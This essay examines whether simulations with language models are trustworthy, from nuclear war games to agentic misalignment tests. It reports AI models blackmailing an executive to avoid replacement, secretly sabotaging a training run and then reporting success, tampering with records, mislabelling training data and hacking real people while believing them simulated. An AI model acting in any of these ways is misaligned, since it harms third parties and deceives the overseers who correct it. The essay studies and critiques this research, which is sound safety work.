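Researchers can't see the instructions that Moltbook's owners gave their agents, but those instructions exist. For other targets of simulation, there are no data at all. Great powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, nobody polled the farmers of 1850, and a policy that starts next year has no results yet. Hullman and colleagues note that some scholars propose simulating people of the past because there are no data on them. A simulation would be most useful in such cases, but nobody can measure how wrong it is.

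### When success on known cases carries over

The usual reason for trusting such a simulation is that it did well on cases with known answers. How much this supports a claim about a new case depends on what makes the simulation go wrong. If $e(z)$ is its average error in cases of type $z$, its average errors in the tested cases and in the new ones are

$$E_{\text{tested}} = \sum_z e(z)\,P_{\text{tested}}(z), \qquad E_{\text{new}} = \sum_z e(z)\,P_{\text{new}}(z)$$

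The two are sure to match only if each type is equally common in both sets, or if the error is the same for every type. Suppose researchers have tested a simulation of government decisions on 40 trade disputes and 10 border clashes, and its average error was 5 points on the disputes and 15 on the clashes. Its average error across all 50 cases is 7 points, but they should expect an error of 15 in the next border clash. They have no estimate of $e(z)$ for a nuclear crisis, and testing a thousand more trade disputes would not give them one.

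The types that matter here are defined by what causes the errors, which may not be the subject. A new charity's first letter is a familiar case if donors respond to it for the same reasons as to older letters. A nuclear crisis is unfamiliar in ways that have already caused errors. Simulations built from long interviews predicted survey attitudes fairly well but failed when money was at stake, and Verasight's errors were larger on topics that people rarely discuss. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* supports the method but lists generalisation among five challenges that hinder its wide use.

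### Language models as national leaders

In a war game, players take the roles of leaders or commanders and respond to an invented crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) replaced all the players with language models. In each run, eight copies of one model each governed an invented nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.2 to 26.0. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in 30 runs each, while about 7% of the actions chosen by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without post-training, were nuclear.

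The study by Rivera and colleagues provides almost no evidence about leaders. No people played, and the models differed so much from one another that they can't all have resembled real governments. The researchers also say that people in similar games tend to be more cautious. The study was better evidence about AI advisers, because the models did escalate under these prompts, sometimes abruptly. But all five models are now obsolete, and the researchers presented the work as a proof of concept.

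*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a human comparison. In the study, 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three models simulated teams playing the same game. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the difference between GPT-3.5's teams and the experts was not statistically significant. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models matched the experts on fewer actions. However, with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the test could easily have missed a gap of 15 percentage points in how often teams chose an action.

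The simulated discussions were less convincing than the choices. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the teams did. A simulation that responds so little to its players' personalities can't show how a crisis would unfold under different leaders. Even if its results matched the human games perfectly, they would show only that a model can predict how experts play a game, whereas leaders in a real crisis may fear for their lives.

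The study bears more directly on whether a government should use an AI adviser. The president's instructions in the game were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Including these instructions made GPT-3.5 *more* likely to fire at Chinese vessels.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model made a concession.

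That rate is hard to believe as a forecast of what leaders would do. If it applied to real crises, the probability of three comparable ones all ending without nuclear use would be $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. Payne acknowledges that no crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use, but suggests that this record may suffer from survivorship bias, because we can observe only the crises that ended well. That argument is somewhat plausible for wars that would leave nobody to study them, but much less so for battlefield nuclear use, which people would have survived and recorded.

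The game's design probably explains part of the result. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Payne based the leaders' profiles on the early Cold War, and one scenario included a warning to the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. Claude cited this warning when it escalated. The software also made some nuclear-level actions more extreme at random, to represent accidents, and this caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks.

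Payne replies that the historical framing can't have dictated the models' choices, because they behaved very differently in the same roles. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't explain their shared willingness to use nuclear weapons. Each model also kept its own style whichever leader it played, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use these simulations to study leaders.

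The most useful finding for anyone assessing AI advisers is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of its open-ended games. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have considered it restrained. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

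Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested advice more directly. They asked eight models what a given state should do in 151 scenarios, varied the state and the framing, and repeated every prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. No model recommended actual use in more than 1.9% of answers. All five answers agreed for only 43% of these prompts, so a single answer doesn't reliably predict what a model will advise next time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could reflect a stereotype or a sensible reading of the country's position, and the researchers say their design can't distinguish between the two.

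A long game gives players many chances to escalate, so these percentages can't be compared directly with Payne's. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 45% of games would include it.

A game's rules can also make a recommendation look more alarming than it is. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a game designed so that launching a nuclear strike is always the best move, so a model that recommends it may just be playing well. Even so, some models recommended it far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English, which is worrying in an adviser.

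### People of the past

Simulations of the past have one advantage over simulations of a future war because many people in the past left writing behind. In *Simulating Subjects*, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) argue more generally that language models could simulate realistic members of many social and cultural groups, because the models learn those groups' perspectives and styles from huge collections of text. They also identify nine weaknesses of current models, including uniformity, a bias towards socially acceptable answers, and the lack of a fixed place in time (atemporality).

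Language models know about later events, which is a problem when they simulate people from the past. A chatbot playing a shopkeeper in 1910 was trained on accounts of both world wars, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably work. Further training on period text helps only partly. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), text from a model trained this way fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

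Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on old text. One such model, Talkie, was trained only on text from before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents another with an earlier cutoff.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 866 questions with answers from texts of 1831 to 1930. For one question, the model has to choose the answer that the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have given in 1922 about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians had founded a college long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong options, from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay. A model that had learned a single "period view" could easily choose that option.

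The researchers checked whether each model gave the real answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. On questions like this one, which ask for a short passage from a particular viewpoint, Talkie favoured the real answer 25% of the time. A version of Talkie trained on web text did so 14% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, did so 9% of the time. Guessing would score roughly 12% to 25%, depending on the number of options, so Qwen did worse than chance, presumably because some wrong answers were in modern prose, to which it gave a higher probability. When the models wrote their own answers, commercial models did better than the historical ones, but none was fully persuasive.

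A perfect score would show only that a model can write as people wrote at the time. Underwood and colleagues caution that a model of texts may not capture the minds of the people who wrote them. Many farmers of 1850 left no writing, so there is nothing to test simulations of them against. Success in simulating people who did write is weak evidence that a model can simulate those who didn't, because the lack of writing is itself a likely cause of error.

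In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, Crockett and Messeri argue that using simulated participants to include more diverse populations may create "illusions of generalizability", where researchers believe their findings apply more widely than they do. A reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls this critique "correct but incomplete", because language models can also make it easier to study diverse groups of real people. Historians can't recruit the dead, but they could use a model to find neglected diaries and court records, which would then be the evidence. Crockett and Messeri's objection fully applies to the simulated farmer, who makes a study appear to include farmers when its information comes from other people's writing.

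### A policy that has not started

In June 2026 the Canadian government published a national AI strategy that promised free AI training for everyone. Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) simulated how adults with different skills might receive it in *Conditional Endorsement*. They used GPT-5-mini to run 3,200 agents, based on Canadian participants in an international survey of adult skills, and had each agent rate 20 of the strategy's policies for support and personal benefit. Support ratings were in the upper half of the scale 99.5% of the time, compared with 56.4% for benefit ratings. The figure for benefit was 63.4% among agents whose profiles described heavy use of digital technology at home, but 12.3% among those who had never used a digital device.

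Das and colleagues say that these responses are not estimates of Canadian public opinion. That caution is justified, because we would expect near-unanimous support from a model trained to be agreeable. They also acknowledge that the gap in expected benefit may partly reflect the model's assumptions, since the profiles stated how much technology each person used. They still recommend designing AI training first for people with little digital experience. This may be good advice, but the ratings add little support for it.

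The researchers also had agents with contrasting ratings discuss the policies. In one conversation, the agents suggested that training stipends could interfere with social assistance, forcing people to choose between retraining and basic needs. A civil servant can check the benefit rules for this conflict, and if it exists, it is a real problem no matter how unrealistic the agents were.

In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Yale researcher Claudio Novelli makes a similar distinction for political parties. He accepts their using simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, but not for deciding whether to enter an alliance.

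### Forecasts past the training cutoff

Some unobserved events become observable if researchers wait. They could ask a model whose training text ends in 2019 how Americans would divide over face masks in a pandemic, then compare its answers with polls from 2020. A correct forecast could not come from recalling those polls. With models trained on old text, researchers don't have to wait. They can ask a model with a 1913 cutoff about the 1920s, then repeat the test with other cutoffs. They first have to check that no later text got into the training data. Luo and colleagues built a test of 2,344 historical events partly to check for this.

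Such forecasts are only a partial check, because they cover only the kinds of events that later happened and were recorded. Verasight's forecasts of the Senate races are useful evidence about how well its method predicts elections, but not nuclear crises. A short record also leaves the failure rate uncertain. A simulation that gets 20 out of 20 forecasts right could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. And waiting doesn't reveal what would have happened under a different policy. If Canada offers free training and AI use rises as forecast, it might have risen without the training.

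### Stories about future AI

Researchers can also ask a model to describe how an AI system might take over the world. The story reflects what the prompt and the training text make likely. The novels, films and essays behind it would exist whether or not a takeover was likely, so the model would probably tell a similar story either way, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Some of that text includes careful arguments about real risks, but readers can assess those arguments better by reading them directly.

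The training text may also favour dramatic outcomes. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their models escalated partly because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Writing about the future of AI could have a similar bias, since stories in which nothing goes wrong tend to be dull.

Generating more stories doesn't help, just as simulating more customers wouldn't have helped the packaging firm. The share of stories that end in a takeover also depends on the prompt, and might well change if the prompt asked for a government report on the same decade. Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. If a plot has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 33% chance.

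A story can still reveal a possibility that nobody had considered. Suppose the AI system in one story keeps its access to a company's computers because nobody closed a former contractor's account. Security staff can look for such accounts and close any they find without estimating how likely a takeover is. But they shouldn't be reassured if a danger appears in none of the stories, because a model that answers the same prompt many times tends to repeat itself.

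## What does a fictional scenario reveal about the AI system placed in it?

A model's story about a rogue AI system is weak evidence about the future, but the same model could also be running a company's email. Researchers therefore place models in invented situations as AI agents, give them tools and record what they do. The model itself is the subject of study, so researchers don't have to show that it resembles a person. However, it is difficult to infer how a model would behave in a real company from how it behaves in an invented one.

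### The blackmail experiment

The best-known test of this kind is a 2025 Anthropic study in which each model played Alex, an AI agent that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's assigned goal was to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a more global strategy, and that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex that day with a system that supported the change. They also revealed that Kyle was having an affair. Alex could accept the replacement or use the affair to stop it, but nobody told it to blackmail anyone.

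The researchers ran 16 models 100 times each and varied the two possible motives, the threat of replacement and a conflict of goals, separately. In one version, Alex faced replacement but had no assigned goal, and the emails described the new system as having the same priorities. A control version included neither motive.

| Model | Blackmail with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail with replacement only |
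|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

No model blackmailed Kyle in the control version, so knowing his secret wasn't enough. GPT-4.1 blackmailed him only when it had a goal to protect, while for Claude Opus 4 the threat of replacement was nearly enough by itself. In a related test, a supposed rival company that shared Alex's goal asked for confidential blueprints. All 16 models leaked them in at least some runs, even though the emails guaranteed Alex would not be replaced. Explicit rules helped only partly, and Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when the researchers told it not to use personal affairs as leverage.

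Anthropic acknowledged how artificial the situation was. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They also closed off the alternatives by including emails that implied colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and the rest of the board could not be reached. They warned that a model may use the affair simply because the prompt mentions it, which they called a "Chekhov's gun" effect. They knew of no such behaviour in real use and did not expect it to be common.

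### Newer models, newer failures

Anthropic's later models do far better on the original tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a misbehaviour rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored close to zero on blackmail, but Anthropic had trained it on invented dilemmas much like the test. In situations unlike those dilemmas, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A low score is therefore better evidence about a model that wasn't trained on dilemmas like those in the test.

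The same team also tried a less direct approach, training Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. An AI auditor played the people and computer systems around the tested model. The researchers reviewed the transcripts and described four kinds of failure: secretly sabotaging work, helping to conceal fraud, knowingly mislabelling another model's behaviour, and coaching an employee to leak information.

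The sabotage took place in a fictional Google DeepMind project. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a research agent, objected to a training run that it believed would stop another model from withdrawing its consent. After the project lead overruled it, Gemini replaced the key data with zeros, so the training changed nothing, and reported success. It admitted this only when the lead asked pointed questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of the scenario, while the other 11 models did so in one of 220 runs combined. Several of those models also blocked or changed the work without permission, but told the team.

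In the fraud scenario, the founder of a failing startup asked for help closing it down, including changing records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Here the models mostly did as the user asked, so the failure was harmful obedience.

These figures don't rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues had adjusted each scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro in the sabotage case. Another model might fail just as often in a scenario designed around its own weaknesses. The sample is also small. Gemini intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%, and that interval applies only to repeated runs of the same scenario.

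### Playing a part

A common objection is that such experiments test how a model continues a story. Shanahan and colleagues anticipated the behaviour in 2023, arguing that training text contains many stories in which AI systems attack people to save themselves, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, so a model given a suitable prompt will play that role. They cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a user that, if it had to choose, it would probably put its own survival before the user's.

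The blogger nostalgebraist raised the objection against the blackmail study in particular. In the essay *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist had argued that developers left the Assistant character badly underspecified, so models fill it in partly from what people write about AI. Models also readily go along with whatever a prompt implies. When nostalgebraist replaced the name in one of Claude's standard prompts with "Clonge", the model described itself as Clonge and said Anthropic had given it the name.

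Nearly every detail in the blackmail scenario points toward blackmail. The story includes a secret, a deadline, a single person who can stop the replacement, and nobody else to appeal to. A reader asked what happens next would probably guess blackmail. A model that merely continues stories well would therefore write it, and so would a model that tries to preserve itself in ordinary work. Blackmail is about equally likely under both explanations, so observing it gives little evidence for one over the other. Anthropic's control version doesn't separate them either, because removing the threat of replacement removes both the motive for self-preservation and the plot that leads to blackmail.

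Anthropic's own later research supports much of this. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as its pre-training text suggested an AI would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained models on invented stories about AI systems behaving well, none of them about blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories, along with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This doesn't prove that fiction caused the blackmail, because the models may have learned good behaviour more generally from the stories, but it is what we would expect if the role-play account were right.

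Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the study, accepts that the model was probably continuing what looked like fiction, but argues that this doesn't excuse its behaviour. Everything a model does comes from predicting what fits the context, and nobody knows how often a model treats ordinary use as fiction too. Anthropic had trained Claude not to behave this way even in unrealistic situations, and it had no instruction to blackmail anyone, so the result exposed a gap in the training. A model that does harm whenever its situation resembles a story is unsafe, because real situations sometimes resemble stories.

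Hubinger is right that the blackmail is a fault. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, someone tricked into sending real money would take little comfort in knowing that the AI system was only playing a role. This fits with nostalgebraist's suggestion, in the discussion of *the void*, that developers should encourage models to treat every situation as real because models can't reliably tell whether it is.

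The explanation still matters for predicting when the fault will appear. If dramatic cues trigger it, the danger lies mainly in real situations that resemble thrillers, but if the model generally tries to avoid being replaced, the danger extends to every routine software upgrade. Making the scenario less dramatic should help distinguish these explanations.

### A duller scenario

nostalgebraist tried this with Claude Opus 4, using three variants of the version without a goal conflict and running each ten times. The company was now switching one product feature from Claude to a model from OpenAI, as real companies do. The characters behaved more professionally and the schedule was less rushed. Two of the variants kept the affair, and the third left it out.

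Claude blackmailed someone in only 1 of the 30 runs, compared with 86% in Anthropic's version. Part of the drop came from ten runs that contained no affair to exploit. nostalgebraist suspected that the rewriting also contributed, by making it less clear that no other decision-maker was available. But in about half of the runs, Claude still tried to undermine the switch. It often told other employees about the affair or invented technical reasons why the change was unsafe, and in its written reasoning it described the switch as something like its own death. nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original result, because it was easier to imagine Claude receiving such emails in real use.

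In one variant, nostalgebraist removed a single instruction from Anthropic's original prompt, which had told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. None of the ten runs without that instruction contained self-preserving reasoning, and Claude mostly tried to help the switch succeed. If the true rate of such reasoning had still been one half, the probability of ten clean runs would have been about 1 in 1,000, so the instruction almost certainly mattered. But a rate of 20% would produce ten clean runs about one time in nine, so these runs can't show that the behaviour had disappeared completely.

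Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in the original scenario without the instruction, so the dramatic plot was enough by itself. In at least one more ordinary setting, however, its self-preservation depended heavily on a sentence that many developers might think harmless. This is more useful to a company than the 96% figure, because the company can check its own prompts for similar wording. It also counts against both simple explanations, because the model didn't always resist replacement and could resist it without a dramatic plot.

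### From an invented inbox to a real victim

nostalgebraist's main complaint was not that the scenario was unrealistic, but that Anthropic hadn't explained how the result would lead to real harm. Such an explanation, called a threat model, would need four links. Some situation arises in the real world. It leads to the model receiving text similar to the test. The model responds as it did in the test. The response then makes the real situation worse in some clear way. The probability of harm is

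$$P(\text{harm}) = P(S)\,P(I \mid S)\,P(R \mid S, I)\,P(H \mid S, I, R)$$

where $S$ is the situation, $I$ the similar input, $R$ the response and $H$ the harm.

The blackmail scenario combines an AI agent with unsupervised access to email, a plan to replace that agent, and a damaging secret about the person in charge. Companies give agents access to email and regularly replace one model with another. The secret, an affair in this scenario, is the rare part, but an agent could exploit many other kinds of secret.

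The second link looks weaker. In a real company, the few relevant emails would be scattered among thousands about invoices and meetings, and an engineer might change the model without anyone mentioning it in an email that the agent reads. But an attacker could send the company fake emails that closely copy the test. The agent would then receive nearly the same text, whether or not anyone planned to replace it.

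Anthropic measured the third link, but only for its own prompts. The rate was very high for several 2025 models, but it depends on prompt details such as the instruction that nostalgebraist removed, and it has fallen to about zero for newer Claude models. The fourth link holds if the agent can send the message by itself, but a person who had to approve every email would probably stop the threat.

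Suppose the situation arises in 1 of every 100,000 deployments, the agent sees the relevant text in half of those, and half of the resulting threats do harm. With a blackmail rate of 96%, harm would occur in 2.4 of every million deployments. If the situation instead arose in 1 of every 1,000 deployments, harm would occur in 240 of every million. The experiment didn't measure how often such situations occur, so we can't tell from it which figure is closer to the truth.

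AI agents have coerced real people in some cases. Lynch and colleagues describe one in which an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of charting software. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent tried to pressure him into reversing the decision by publishing a personal attack on him, rather than by threatening to reveal a secret. One incident is little evidence of how often this happens, but it makes the general worry harder to dismiss as a product of contrived prompts.

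### What the chimpanzees can teach

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that psychologists once made a similar mistake about apes. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which looked as if she had invented a phrase. The excitement faded after another psychologist, Herbert Terrace, recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

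Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, see the same weaknesses in research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI system to have. They argue that the field relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes outputs in terms of beliefs and intentions without good reason. They say the blackmail scenario resembles the trainers' cues because its design encouraged the behaviour the researchers then reported. They compare the model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about how the actor behaves at home.

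The comparison is only partly fair to the blackmail study, which counted outcomes over 100 runs per model and included a control version. Hubinger's reply also points to a weakness in the actor analogy, which is that an actor knows when the play is over, while a model may keep playing a role when it has access to a real email account.

Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model that misbehaves only when instructed to is less worrying, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. That is reasonable in general, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 37% of runs after being told not to. This doesn't establish a hidden motive, because the model's instructions also gave it a conflicting goal, but it does show that prohibiting blackmail didn't reliably prevent it.

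Their demand for better controls is the most useful part of the critique. They suggest testing whether a model also wavers between conflicting instructions when the subject is harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If it does, a failure to shut down on request may reflect confusion about which instruction to follow rather than a sinister motive. Researchers should also state their hypothesis in advance, measure how often the behaviour occurs, and vary how directly the prompt suggests it.

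The mislabelling experiments by Lynch and colleagues come close to this standard. A model judged transcripts in which another model refused an order on ethical grounds. It had to label whether that model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one condition, the researchers told the judge that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. In another, they used the same transcripts but told the judge this about those labelled "compliant".

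Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases when the correct one would discourage refusals, but in only 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. Confusion about the transcripts can't explain the difference. Vague wording contributed, because Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time with a stricter definition of compliance. But under the original definition, it still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases when the prompt explicitly allowed it to decline.

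This experiment also has a more convincing threat model than the blackmail test. AI companies already use models to label training data, a judge in real use would receive similarly short text, and a false label could directly affect what a later model learns. The least convincing part is the sentence announcing the consequence, which a developer could leave out. When the researchers removed it, the error rate of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, fell from 85.6% to 27.8%. They also chose transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend, such as opposing mass surveillance, so the rates don't show how often these models mislabel ordinary material.

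### What can happen and how often

Hubinger defends the blackmail study as an existence proof, which shows that something can happen without estimating how often. The rate of blackmail in real use depends on which situations arise and how often, just as a simulation's average error depends on the mix of cases. The study reports the rate in one situation, which the researchers had revised to make blackmail more likely, so its 96% figure is compatible with almost any average rate in real use. Headlines that present this figure as a general tendency to blackmail people are therefore wrong, but it is also wrong to infer that an artificial test can't reveal anything about a real system.

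A scenario can be useful evidence even if it is uncommon, because a single counterexample refutes a universal claim and gives developers a specific failure to investigate. Before the study, a developer might have believed that safety training prevented a model from blackmailing anyone unless somebody asked it to. The results showed that this was false for most of the models tested, whatever the cause. Anthropic then investigated this failure, which led to training methods that worked beyond the original scenario.

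Showing that bad behaviour is possible also matters more when someone is trying to cause harm. A company needs to know how often a system behaves badly in the situations its business ordinarily produces. If it faces attackers, who can choose the situation, it also needs to know how badly the system behaves in the worst one. Deliberately searching for bad behaviour is a sensible way to find out. The prompt that triggers it may be artificial, but that offers little protection if an attacker can put the prompt in an email.

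Even an existence proof has to be repeatable. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out, which may be a mistake if it happens once but suggests cheating if it keeps happening. A single alarming transcript is likewise not enough, but the blackmail result is repeatable, since blackmail occurred in 96 of 100 runs.

Researchers could also report how hard they had to search for a failure. One that appears in the third prompt someone tries is more worrying for ordinary use than one that takes hundreds of revisions, even if each final prompt produces its failure 96% of the time. Hubinger describes the longer-term plan as searching from both ends, starting with highly fictional scenarios in which models misbehave and realistic ones in which they don't, to find the most realistic scenario that still produces the failure. nostalgebraist's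 software switch, which took one person a few days, was a step in that direction.

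## Does the evidence survive if the model thinks nothing is real?

A realistic scenario is of limited use if the model doesn't treat it as real. The model may conclude that the people in it are invented, or that someone is testing its ethics, and then behave differently than it would in actual use. These two conclusions tend to distort the test's results in opposite directions.

### Two beliefs, two errors

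*Simulation awareness* is a model's belief, right or wrong, that the people, services or data it meets are not real. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A pilot practising alone in a flight simulator knows that the passengers don't exist, and may try a landing that would be reckless with real passengers. During an exam in a real aircraft, the same pilot knows that the danger is real and that an examiner is watching, and will probably fly more carefully than usual.

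Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, apply similar reasoning to AI models. If a model thinks its victims are simulated, a test may overestimate how often it would do harm in real use. If it thinks the test is about its ethics, the test may underestimate this. Both errors have the same form. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the model holds the belief, $m_1$ its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and $m_0$ its rate when it doesn't. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the same in the test as in real use, then

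$$\text{rate}_{\text{test}} - \text{rate}_{\text{use}} = (a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{use}})(m_1 - m_0)$$

A model's belief that it is being tested causes no error if that belief is equally common in the test and in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A request to change another AI model's values may look like a test wherever it appears. If companies really give models such work, and the models are just as suspicious of it there, the test still represents real use. A tool that returns obviously fake results is a bigger problem, because it exists only in the test.

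What a model thinks the test is for also matters. A model in a hacking contest may know that it is a test of skill without suspecting that anyone is checking whom it hacks. Researchers therefore look specifically for signs that a model suspects an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether it behaves as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

### What Claude did when it called the situation real

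In one version of its 2025 blackmail experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to work out, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, Claude called the situation an evaluation 64.8% of the time and real 21.4% of the time, and did not commit to either in the rest. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real, but in only 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

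If Claude had blackmailed the executive because it thought the story was a game, we would expect more blackmail in the runs it called a test. The result instead suggests that artificial scenarios can make a model look safer than it is. Excluding the undecided runs, Claude suspected an evaluation in 75% of runs and blackmailed the executive in 19%. If it suspected an evaluation in only 1% of similar real cases, the formula above would put its blackmail rate in those cases at about 55%.

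That calculation assumes that what Claude wrote about its situation caused the difference in behaviour. The experiment can't show this, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which runs Claude would call real. In some runs, Claude may have become cautious early on, which made it more likely both to suspect a test and to behave well. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action.

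Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in at least 86% of runs. With it, the rate was at most 30%, even counting every undecided run as blackmail. Anthropic suggests that Claude normally assumes its situation is real, since the rate was high again only in runs where Claude said it was. But the rate in those runs was 55%, still well below 86%, so raising the question probably made Claude more careful even when it concluded that the situation was real.

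### The incident of July 2026

Claude Opus 4 was mostly right when it called its scenario a test. A year later, a newer Anthropic model, Mythos 5, treated a real person as part of a simulation.

The UK AI Security Institute tested how well AI agents could hack with a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, as was standard in its hacking tests at the time, and the usual safeguards against misuse were off. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

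In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used deception to try to get harmful code into software maintained by a person with no connection to the test. In its reasoning, it called its targets "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. The attempt failed and, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), caused no real-world harm. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute did not yet know to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

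The mistake would be easier to excuse if someone had told the model that everything was simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet, where they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious. Such incidents therefore seem rare, although most of those transcripts probably gave a model no opportunity to cause one.

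### Sixteen pieces of evidence

Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known the person was real. During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added as many as 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. Another AI model supplied the responses of websites and tools, so nothing Mythos 5 did could reach anyone.

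They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added evidence. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25, so its true rate of continuing in this situation is very probably above 86%.

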